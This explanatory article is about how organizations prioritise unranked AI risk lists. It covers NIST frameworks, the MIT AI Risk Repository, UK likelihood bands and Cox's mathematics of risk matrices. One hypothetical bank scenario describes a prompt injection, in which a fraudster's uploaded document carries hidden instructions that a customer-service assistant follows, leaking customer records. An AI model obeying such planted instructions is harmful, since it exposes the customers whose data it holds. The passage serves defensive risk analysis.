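# Unranked AI risk lists and how organizations set priorities among harms of very different severity

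## Risk lists, risk registers and likelihood-impact matrices

Risk management is the practice of working out what could go wrong, how probable and how harmful it would be, and what to do about it. Engineers, insurers and civil servants used its tools long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence, and organizations that build or buy AI systems have mostly adopted them unchanged. A *risk register* is an organization's table of its risks, with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each. A *risk matrix* is a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, in which the score or colour of each cell shows the priority of the risks in it. For AI, organizations often apply these tools to a list of risks that someone outside the organization drew up.

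Peter Slattery and colleagues, who built the MIT AI Risk Repository, reviewed 74 frameworks, found 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this classification. Subdomain 1.2 covers content that users should not see, including content as mild as profanity. Subdomain 4.2 covers the use of AI to develop weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. The numbers show which theme each subdomain belongs to, not the size of the risk. A list like this, with no order, weights or severity levels, is a *flat list*. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's slide deck for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows all 24 subdomains side by side.

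The worry about unranked lists is that an organization working through one will devote similar effort to profanity and pathogens. This worry combines several claims, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

*Likelihood* is the probability that an event happens within a stated period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that statisticians distinguish "likelihood" from "probability", but risk managers treat them as synonyms. *Severity*, which many sources call impact or consequence, is how much harm follows if the event happens.

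Multiplying likelihood by the size of the harm gives the *expected loss*. A 2% chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $1 million, and so does a 50% chance of losing $2 million. An organization that cared only about averages would treat the two risks alike, but an organization that would go bankrupt if it lost $50 million has good reason to treat them differently.

Often nobody has the figures for such a calculation, so people rate risks on an *ordinal scale* instead. The numbers on this scale show only order, like finishing places in a race. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

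### A scale for severity and a scale for likelihood

The severity scale that matters most for AI comes from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts in late 2025 how much harm each of the 24 risks might do by 2030. The scale has five levels, each described for ten kinds of harm, from deaths to the erosion of democratic norms. The table shows three of the ten, with the financial bands as given in two documents.

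| Level | Physical harm | Privacy | Financial loss in Saeri and colleagues | Financial loss in Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | Under $10,000 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million to $100 million |
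| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to societal collapse of privacy | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 million to $100 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

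The two financial columns differ at level 4. Saeri and colleagues explain that catastrophic loss originally began at $10 billion in their version, but pilot testing showed that some harms, including cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. They raised that threshold to $100 billion but didn't change the top of the severe band, leaving a gap in which a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. Thompson extends the severe band to $100 billion and notes that ambiguous cases round down. The experts worked from the version with the gap, so their answers have to be interpreted using that version.

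The levels are also very wide. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold range, and level 5 has no ceiling, so it includes both a disaster that kills two million people and human extinction. The columns also don't necessarily match each other. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in", which they place at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

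For likelihood, the most useful public scale belongs to the British government. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the published version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The accompanying UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks in it and plots them on a five-by-five matrix with these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | As a frequency |
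|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Less than 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 to 5 in 500 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 5 to 25 in 500 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 25 to 125 in 500 |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 125 in 500 |

Each boundary is five times the one before. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely. The scale works for floods and blackouts but less well for AI-assisted fraud, which happens daily, because an event with a 30% chance gets the same score of 5 as one that is practically certain.

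The percentages also cover different periods. Those for accidents and natural hazards cover five years, while those for terrorist and cyber attacks cover two because malicious threats change faster. This difference can change a risk's score. A 12% chance over two years (score 4) amounts to about 27% over five years (score 5) if the danger stays constant. Assessors always score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event once they have set aside highly unlikely extremes, which include some of the disputed harms from AI.

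The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI itself is not on this matrix. The matrix's bands are still useful for gauging AI risks, but the results are not official British assessments.

Severity words can also mean different things in different documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyberattack on water infrastructure that the register rates "moderate", level 3 of 5, which covers up to 200 deaths. On the expert survey's scale, 150 deaths would be "severe", level 4. Readers who compare "catastrophic" ratings from two documents therefore need to check the threshold each one uses.

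### One risk on its way to a budget

In this hypothetical example, a bank runs a customer-service assistant on another company's AI model. The bank's figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The risk is security vulnerabilities in AI systems, subdomain 2.2 on the Slattery list.

Before the bank saw the list, its compilers had chosen how finely to divide risks into categories, and they could have divided them differently. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons & cyberattacks" includes both state programmes for autonomous weapons and lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. The bank's leaders should also already have decided how much risk they will tolerate. Some industries set this limit as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The bank's limit for a chatbot is more likely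 to be a sentence in a policy.

The bank's risk staff now decide which of the 24 items apply to it and turn each of those into an entry in the register. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public instructions in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide for cybersecurity risk whose template would suit most other kinds. They ask for a specific scenario, because an analyst can't assess a statement like "I'm worried about floods". A usable entry names the source of the threat, the weakness, the asset and the resulting harm. So the bank's security officer writes that a fraudster could upload a document with hidden instructions, the assistant could follow them, and the account records of 400,000 customers could leave the bank. The template's twelve columns include likelihood, impact, an exposure rating that combines the two, the type and cost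 of the response, and a risk owner who is accountable for the result.

Severity in the list meant harm to anybody, but under the guide, staff judge impact by its effect on the enterprise's own mission and business objectives. For the bank, the two overlap because customers' losses lead to compensation, fines and closed accounts. They overlap much less for a developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon. The victims' losses won't appear in the developer's accounts, so unless its leaders count preventing such deaths among their objectives, the impact column will include only the lawsuits, new regulation and bad press.

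Someone then has to estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk. Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative estimates where data exist, accept labels such as low, medium and high where they do not, and warn against availability bias, the habit of focusing on threats that come readily to mind. The bank's analysts estimate an 8% chance over five years and a loss of $30 million, for an expected loss of $2.4 million. On the two scales above, the risk rates 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity.

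With those scores the risk goes onto the matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, describe the appeal: a manager can compare hazards at a glance and see what a given measure would do to each. Many organizations go on to multiply the two scores, here 4 × 3 = 12. The important choices belong to whoever designed the grid, perhaps years earlier, and fixed where the bands end and which cells are red. The $2.4 million has dropped out of sight by now. A 20% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $18 million, more than seven times as much, and it sits in the same cell with the same 12. (Matrices have worse problems than this one, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically.)

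The risk owner might propose responding by cutting off the assistant's access to account records, and enters the projected cost in the register. NIST describes in a companion volume how these costs contribute to a composite view of risk across the enterprise. Staff higher up merge the registers of different departments and extract a *risk profile*, a ranked inventory of only the most significant risks. Senior leaders use the profile to choose which risks to address, to allocate resources and to assign responsibility.

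A rating therefore has much of its effect by determining whether a risk enters the profile. A risk that is left out may never come before the people who control the budget. Ratings have less influence among the risks that are included, because executives can fund a risk rated 12 ahead of one rated 15 when the fix is cheap or a regulator is waiting for it.

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Under this approach, a company must apply specified safeguards once a model can perform some dangerous task well enough. A threshold indicates that a harm is possible, but not how probable or how large it is, so thresholds alone cannot be used to rank dangers.

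### Three claims about attention

Here, "attention" means things that can be counted: money spent, staff assigned, tests run and public disclosures made. These are not interchangeable. Mentioning biological weapons in an annual report takes almost no effort, while testing a model for biological misuse requires specialists and months of work, and a company may do one without the other.

Testing whether organizations spread their attention evenly across risks requires counting the same unit for every risk across the same organizations. With 24 risks, an even split would give each about 4% of the total. Budgets and staff numbers would be the best evidence, but companies rarely publish them by risk. Disclosures are easier to collect but less detailed, since a company can mention every risk and still spend unevenly on them.

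**Attention is misdirected.** Testing this claim requires a standard for how attention should be divided, which counting alone cannot provide. The standard depends on estimates of how large each harm is, how much an extra dollar would reduce it, and who is in a position to act. The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides estimates of size and views on who is responsible, but it does not cover which mitigations work. Attention can also be misdirected without being spread evenly, as when a company concentrates nearly everything on two or three risks and picks the wrong ones. The bank above might be right to spend nothing on biological weapons, since it has hardly any means of preventing them.

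**The list or the matrix is the cause.** To show this, a study has to change the format and keep everything else the same. Sutherland and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments. They randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to one of three versions of a matrix or to a short paragraph of text, gave them all hypothetical flood risks, and compared their answers. The study mainly tested comprehension, and members of the public answering an online survey are quite different from a risk committee with a budget. Still, random assignment rules out explanations that company records can't. Outside experiments, the closest substitutes are comparing the same organizations before and after they adopt a matrix, or tracing a particular decision back to a particular rating.

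There are serious rival explanations, any of which could skew the budget of a company that had never used a flat list or a coloured grid. Companies can be fined for breaking privacy law, customers ask about bias, and people still remember last year's incident. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while the benefit goes to society at large.

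## What AI frameworks say about ranking risks

If an unranked list distorts priorities, the instructions that come with it matter as much as the list. A company that receives twelve unranked risks with a firm request to rank them by severity is in a different position from one that receives only the list. NIST has published both a flat list and a request to rank, in two documents eighteen months apart, so its texts are the best place to check what organizations are supposed to do.

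### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

The flat list is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement that applies the framework of the same name to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The easiest way to tell the two documents apart is the supplement's number, AI 600-1. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden, and organizations use it voluntarily. The table lists the twelve risks in NIST's order, with their places in the April 2024 draft. The last column counts the suggested actions that NIST tags with each risk in the final version. One action can have several tags.

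| Place | Risk | What it covers | Place in draft | Actions tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 1 | 31 |
| 2 | Confabulation | Confident false output | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | 3 | 31 |
| 4 | Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | 4 | 29 |
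| 5 | Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, overly uniform output | 11 | 57 |
| 7 | Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI systems, emotional entanglement with them | 6 | 58 |
| 8 | Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | 7 | 73 |
| 9 | Information security | Help for hackers, attacks on AI systems | 8 | 51 |
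| 10 | Intellectual property | Copyright infringement, exposed trade secrets | 9 | 28 |
| 11 | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data and components from third parties | 12 | 36 |

NIST lists the risks alphabetically. "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" was eleventh in April and moved up to sixth because NIST renamed it "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", not because anyone considered it more important. Weapons of mass destruction come first only because NIST abbreviates them to CBRN, and would have come last under the heading "Weapons".

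The number of actions per risk varies widely because the working group behind the profile concentrated on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance, which means records of where a piece of content came from. Provenance work mostly falls under information integrity, which is why that risk has 73 actions. Weapons and intellectual property have almost the same number, 31 and 28, but this doesn't show that the profile treats them as equally important, because actions differ greatly in the effort they require. One of the CBRN actions is to set up a plan, before developing highly capable models, for testing them periodically for weapons-related misuse. That could occupy a team of specialists for months, while one of the information integrity actions, adding a module on content transparency to existing staff training, might take a week.

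NIST leaves ranking optional, writing that organizations may choose to divide their resources according to how severe and how likely the harms are. Even this is firmer than the April draft. The corresponding sentence there covered how risks manifest, their direct impacts and their "failure modes", but not severity or likelihood.

Some of the suggested actions come closer to a ranking. NIST suggests that organizations keep an up-to-date hierarchy of their generative AI risks, but it tags this action only with harmful bias. It also suggests factors to consider when defining risk tiers, and lists harm to public safety alongside obscene or untruthful output. The most explicit instruction, to "enumerate and rank" risks by likelihood and potential impact, concerns deepfakes, disinformation and tampered content rather than all twelve risks. NIST also recommends a plan for halting the development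 or deployment of any system that poses unacceptable risk, and tags it with CBRN, information security and information integrity. A reader could infer from these details that some of the twelve risks are graver than others, but NIST does not rank them.

### Sorting by cause instead of severity

In the April draft, NIST asked the public whether it should sort the twelve risks into technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society or the wider ecosystem. These categories group harms by where they come from or what they affect, rather than by how large they are.

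In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett et al., 2024), six researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, proposed three other ways to sort the list: by stage of the AI lifecycle, by the input involved (data, algorithms or computing power), or by the kind of actor who might contribute to the harm. They argued that mitigation is the most important work in risk management, so risks that call for similar action by similar people should be grouped together. These groups have little to do with severity. Sorting by actor puts CBRN and intellectual property together under malicious users, and sorting by lifecycle puts CBRN in a group with confabulation. A manager could use these groups to decide which team should handle each risk, but they'd be little help in deciding which team to fund first.

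Murray and colleagues advised NIST to state the scope of its list, including whether it covered all levels of harm or only significant ones. That would set a minimum severity for inclusion but wouldn't rank the harms above it. They wanted NIST to mark each action as core or non-core, because it had labelled most parts of the draft "foundational", which left readers with several hundred foundational actions. This would rank actions rather than harms, but a company short of staff might well find it more useful. They also asked for a dedicated safety policy on catastrophic risks, with commitments to evaluate models and to pause development if safety measures fell short of a model's capabilities.

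In the final version of its Generative AI Profile, NIST moved its three risk groups to a footnote and presented them there as one possible way to categorize the risks. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and the misuse group includes both chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and obscene content.

NIST's omissions from the list probably matter more than how it might have ranked the remaining risks. Murray and colleagues had proposed six additions, including loss of human control over AI systems, and NIST adopted none of them as separate items. It also cut two phrases from the definition of human-AI configuration, one about misaligned or mis-specified goals and one about deceptive behaviour by AI systems. NIST explains that the final profile covers risks with an existing evidence base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It evidently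 applied this rule flexibly, because it kept CBRN while citing research in which the language models of the time gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. The rule still excluded some of the harms that would be candidates for the top of any severity scale, and a company that builds its risk register from the twelve items won't score those harms at all.

### The request to rank

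NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. According to its subsection on prioritization, unrealistic hopes of eliminating risk can lead organizations to waste scarce resources and can make triage, the sorting of cases by urgency, impractical. NIST wants organizations to recognize that "not all AI risks are the same" and to give the highest risks the most urgent and thorough treatment.

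Under the framework's numbered outcomes, an organization first documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified (MAP 5.1). It then chooses its measurements, starting with the most significant risks (MEASURE 1.1), and prioritizes treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods" (MANAGE 1.2). The last criterion allows an organization to put a smaller risk first when it knows how to reduce that risk but not the larger one.

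NIST goes further in two places and makes severity decisive. It says that safety risks that could cause serious injury or death call for the most urgent priority, whatever the system. It also says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. This second provision is a stopping rule. It halts the project, whereas a ranking may let the organization fund several cheaper items ahead of the catastrophic risk.

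NIST states in the 2024 profile that the framework's activities already apply to generative AI. A company that adopts both documents therefore has no basis in the text for treating the twelve risks alike. NIST does not ask organizations to spread their effort evenly.

NIST leaves the hardest judgements to the organization. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and the passage on stopping gives no death toll or dollar figure for "catastrophic", so each developer, with revenue at stake, decides when the rule applies to its own product.

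Some of NIST's 2023 suggestions for setting priorities could also draw attention away from the gravest harms. NIST writes that higher initial priority may suit systems trained on personal or other sensitive data and systems whose outputs affect people, while lower priority may suit systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data. These are sensible signs of privacy and discrimination risk, but a model for designing biological molecules can learn entirely from scientific data that contains nothing personal. NIST does caution that systems with no human users can still have safety implications downstream, and its 2024 profile explicitly discusses biological design tools, but a company using the 2023 suggestions as a quick filter could still miss these tools.

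Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote a supplement to the NIST framework, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, with more specific advice on events with catastrophic consequences for a whole society. They revised it in February 2023, a few weeks after NIST released the framework.

These texts show what organizations are asked to do, but they are weak evidence of what organizations actually do. NIST acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself change an organization's culture or provide the right incentives. A company could record a likelihood and a magnitude for every risk, as MAP 5.1 requires, and then spend its budget on whatever a regulator last asked about. Another company could set excellent priorities even if nobody there had read either document.

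### Revisions and the ISO standards

NIST is revising the framework but had announced no new version by autumn 2026. Its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, has a notice of the revision, still lists the 2024 profile, and adds an April 2026 concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. The framework also remains on *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST updated on 30 September 2026.

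The only content change NIST describes is to topics, not ranking. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House instructed the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction applies to the framework, not the profile. If NIST extended it to the profile, it would affect information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. Together these account for more than 130 of the tags in the table above, so the emphasis of official texts can evidently change a lot without a new estimate of harm.

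NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin, introduces draft guidance on expressing all technology risks, including AI risks, in common financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can allocate resources across them. The draft is open for comment until 7 December. Common terms would make it harder to treat a copyright claim and a weapons risk as equals by default. But these terms describe effects on the organization itself, so, like the impact column of a risk register, they would leave out most harm to people outside it.

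Outside the United States, many organizations look to ISO and the IEC, the international standards bodies. In a keynote on the development of AI standards, Schlenoff dates their two main documents on AI risk to 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, from February, gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, from December, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and auditors can certify companies against it. Both leave the organization to set its own risk criteria and assess its risks against them, much as NIST does. NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that ISO/IEC 23894 builds on. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has a procedure for setting priorities, but weak evidence that the priorities are right.

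### Coverage across a thousand documents

NIST and ISO are only two publishers among hundreds, and a few texts can't show whether AI rules as a whole favour some risks over others. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue useful for checking a risk register for omissions, but it doesn't help much with this question, because counting how often a risk appears in it would mainly measure how often researchers have written about that risk.

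A newer project measures how well laws, standards and other governance texts cover each of the repository's subdomains. The texts come from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, researchers in the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since updated the results with more than 1,000 documents from a snapshot of AGORA taken on 23 March 2026.

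Coverage is uneven. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that documents most often cover security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare and rights, risks from multiple interacting AI systems, economic and cultural devaluation, centralization of power, and environmental harm.

The researchers distrust the high count for governance failure. On an earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, they marked the category with an asterisk and explained that the model's understanding of it was too poor for the count to be reliable. The current page describes a related bias, in which the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when governance language is present. This is likely to be a particular problem for governance failure because the category concerns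 the danger that rules and oversight will prove inadequate, and almost any AI law contains language about rules and oversight, whether or not its drafters considered that danger.

The rest of the pattern also deserves some caution. The researchers chose their classifier using only six documents and have not finished a systematic validation. Most of the texts are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. A simple count gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a statute in force.

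Still, severity doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Centralization of power is among the five least covered subdomains, although the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues puts authoritarian lock-in at the top level of its severity scale. The weapons subdomain is in neither the five most covered nor the five least covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal tools exist to deal with it, and how neatly it fits concepts that regulators already use. Privacy does well on all three. If this is right, the format of risk lists has little to do with why lawmakers' attention is uneven.

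### Reasons to leave a list unranked

NIST does not rank its twelve risks by severity, and its documents suggest several reasons why. The most obvious is that severity depends on use. A confabulated recipe ruins a meal, while a confabulated summary of a patient's records, an example in the 2024 profile, could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual", and any fixed order would be wrong for many of the organizations reading the list.

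This argument is persuasive about typical severity but much less so about the worst plausible case. The British government compares 95 national risks by scoring a reasonable worst case for each. An intellectual property dispute might cost billions of dollars, but it is very hard to construct a scenario in which one kills ten thousand people, and easy to construct one for CBRN misuse. Scoring worst cases would support two or three broad bands but not a full ranking, because information security and dangerous content can also reach very high severity and several items would tie. Organizations could still spend different amounts on risks in the same band. The bank with the customer-service assistant, for example, could rightly spend nothing on CBRN.

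People also disagree about values. There is no agreed way to compare a hiring system that discriminates against a million applicants with an accident that kills five people, and a government agency has no special authority to impose one. Even the levels in the expert survey aren't perfectly comparable across kinds of harm. But most of this disagreement concerns the middle of the range. Hardly anyone considers plagiarism as bad as an engineered pandemic. NIST has also already taken a position, since its 2023 framework gives the most urgent priority to risks of death and serious injury. Disagreement about values is a good reason to leave some pairs of risks unranked, but not all of them.

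NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the overview at the agency's AI resource centre, describes the framework as a "consensus resource" that took 18 months and contributions from more than 240 organizations. In such a process, it is far easier to agree that a risk belongs on the list than to agree that it belongs below somebody else's. This is a plausible explanation for flat lists but a weak defence of them, because it concerns the drafters' convenience rather than users' needs, and because the same process produced the stopping rule for catastrophic risks. Alphabetical order may give some protection against politics, but it can't prevent topics from being deleted, which is what the agency was instructed to do when the White House's view of misinformation and climate change quickly altered its instructions.

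The best argument for not ranking risks is probably that rankings go out of date, which an alphabetical list doesn't. In July 2024, studies were finding that language models gave little help to would-be biological attackers. A ranking by expected loss might then have placed CBRN well down the list, and companies might have kept using it as models improved. But this problem comes almost entirely from estimates of likelihood. The number of people an engineered pathogen could kill has changed little since 2024, while the help a model can give in making one may change with each release. NIST could therefore have labelled each risk with the worst harm it might plausibly cause and left organizations using the list to judge likelihood, which is closer to the approach of the EU's Code of Practice and recent laws on catastrophic risk.

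## What the mathematics shows about risk matrices

Organizations that follow NIST's suggestion to rank their risks often use a likelihood-impact matrix. Whether a matrix ranks risks correctly is partly a matter of arithmetic, which anyone can check without knowing how a particular company behaves.

The example below uses the British government's likelihood bands and the expert survey's severity levels, both introduced earlier. Nobody has officially combined these two scales, but many organizations use five-by-five grids like this and multiply the scores.

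| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 30% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 million |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Severity score | 3 | 5 |
| Product of the scores | 15 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 0.3 | 10,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected deaths are about 33,000 times larger. The scores shrink the difference in severity far more than the difference in likelihood. A is 60 times likelier than B and has a likelihood score 2.5 times as high, while B would kill 2 million times as many people but has a severity score less than twice as high.

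Many other numbers would produce the same result. On this grid, any event with more than a 25% chance of killing one person scores at least 15. A catastrophe with a probability of 5% or less scores at most 15, whether it would kill two million people or everybody.

Risks within a single cell can also differ enormously. B's cell covers probabilities from 0.2% to 1% and death tolls of one million or more. The smallest risk in it is a 0.2% chance of a million deaths, or 2,000 expected deaths. The largest is a 1% chance of human extinction, or about 80 million expected deaths, which is 40,000 times as many. The cell next to it, at severity level 4, runs from 0.2 to 10,000 expected deaths. Giving the same rating to risks of such different sizes is called *range compression*. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns of the same problem in counter-terrorism,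 where one threat may be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Risk matrices can underrate frequent small harms as well as rare catastrophes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger spill gets the higher priority. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. AI-assisted fraud, which already fits the top British likelihood band badly, could be underrated in the same way.

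### Cox's three conditions

Better design can prevent some of these errors. In *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005) used antimicrobial risks from animals as an example and found limits on how closely high-medium-low ratings can match numerical ones. Cox (2008) extended the analysis to risk matrices in general in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument step by step.

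In Cox's model, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst harm on the scale. The size of a risk is the product of the two. Horizontal and vertical lines divide the resulting square into cells, and the designer colours each cell red for the highest priority, green for the lowest, and yellow or some other colour for priorities in between.

Risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, because a less severe risk needs a higher likelihood to give the same product of likelihood and severity. The cells have horizontal and vertical sides, which can't follow that curve, so some risks of equal size will get different colours however the designer draws the grid. Cox therefore set three conditions that are weaker than a perfect match between colour and size.

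*Weak consistency* means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. It doesn't restrict the yellow cells. *Betweenness* means that any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one passes through a cell of another colour, so a small increase in likelihood and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red. *Consistent colouring* means that risks of equal size get the same colour as far as the grid allows, though Cox applies this only to red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green cells mirrors this.

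These modest conditions determine most of a matrix's design. Suppose a red cell shares a side with a green one. The curve of equal risk through the middle of that side slopes downwards, so it enters both cells. Some points in the green cell lie above the curve and some in the red cell lie below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. This breaks weak consistency. Red and green cells can therefore never share a side, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

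Now suppose a cell in the lowest likelihood band is red. That band reaches down to zero, so the cell contains risks so unlikely that the product of their likelihood and severity is close to zero, however severe they would be. Some of these risks are smaller than risks in the green corner cell, which also breaks weak consistency. The same argument applies to the lowest severity band.

Adding the other two conditions gives Cox's theorem, which states that every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band must be green, and no cell in the second-lowest band of either can be red. A three-colour, three-by-three matrix then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red.

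The theorem creates a dilemma for anyone using a matrix on catastrophic risks. The lowest British likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2 million deaths (2,000 expected deaths) falls in the same cell as a one-in-a-billion chance of the same harm (0.002 expected deaths). If the designer colours that cell green, the matrix marks the first risk as acceptable. If the designer colours it red because the harm is so severe, the second risk outranks many larger ones. Risk B, at 0.5%, is in the second-lowest band, so a matrix that met all of Cox's conditions could not show it in red either.

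The problem arises because the lowest probability band has no lower limit. If that band covered, say, one in a million to one in 100,000, and the designer left rarer risks off the grid, the argument about near-impossible risks would no longer apply, and the most severe cells in the band could be red. Red and green cells still could not share a side.

Cox measures risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes, such as a loss big enough to cause bankruptcy. A two-axis grid leaves this out. Wall's objection to Cox's measure does little to defend the matrix, though, because the proof about shared sides requires only that a risk gets worse when its likelihood or severity rises. That is as true for a cautious organization as for one that cares only about averages.

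### How many pairs a matrix can compare

Cox also found that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

In a two-by-two matrix that splits both axes at 0.5, hazards that are high on both axes are red, those that are low on both are green, and the rest are yellow. A hazard's size is the product of its two values, so a red hazard is always at least 0.25 and a green one at most 0.25, and the matrix always ranks a red-green pair correctly. If hazards are equally likely to fall anywhere on the grid, a quarter are red and a quarter are green, so one random pair in eight, or 12.5%, consists of one of each. No other kind of pair is sure to be ranked correctly. The matrix doesn't rank two yellow hazards against each other, and it ranks a yellow hazard of 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, below a red one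 of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

Across all random pairs of hazards, this small grid puts about 58% in the right order and about 5% in the wrong order, and gives the rest the same colour. The 12.5% figure is therefore not the grid's accuracy rate. However, a user who sees a yellow hazard ranked above a green one can't tell whether that ranking is one of the errors.

These percentages apply when likelihood and severity are unrelated. The matrix does better if severe hazards also tend to be likely, because most hazards then fall near the diagonal from green to red. If severe hazards tend to be rare, it can do worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out Cox's example, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. With a constant of 0.75 and the same two-by-two grid, a hazard with severity 0.1 has likelihood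 0.65 and size 0.065, and the matrix rates it yellow. A hazard with severity 0.3 has likelihood 0.45 and size 0.135, about twice as large, but the matrix rates it green.

The matrix rates every yellow hazard on this line as riskier than every green one, but the yellow hazards all have risks below 0.125 and the green hazards all have risks of at least 0.125. It therefore puts every yellow-green pair in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

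Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation between frequency and severity to be common, partly because successful risk management makes the most serious hazards rarer. A list of AI risks probably has some of this correlation too, since profanity in a chatbot's output is frequent and mild, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare and terrible. The correlation is unlikely to be as strong as in Cox's example, though, because cyberattacks are both frequent and expensive.

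### Multiplying scores and adding them

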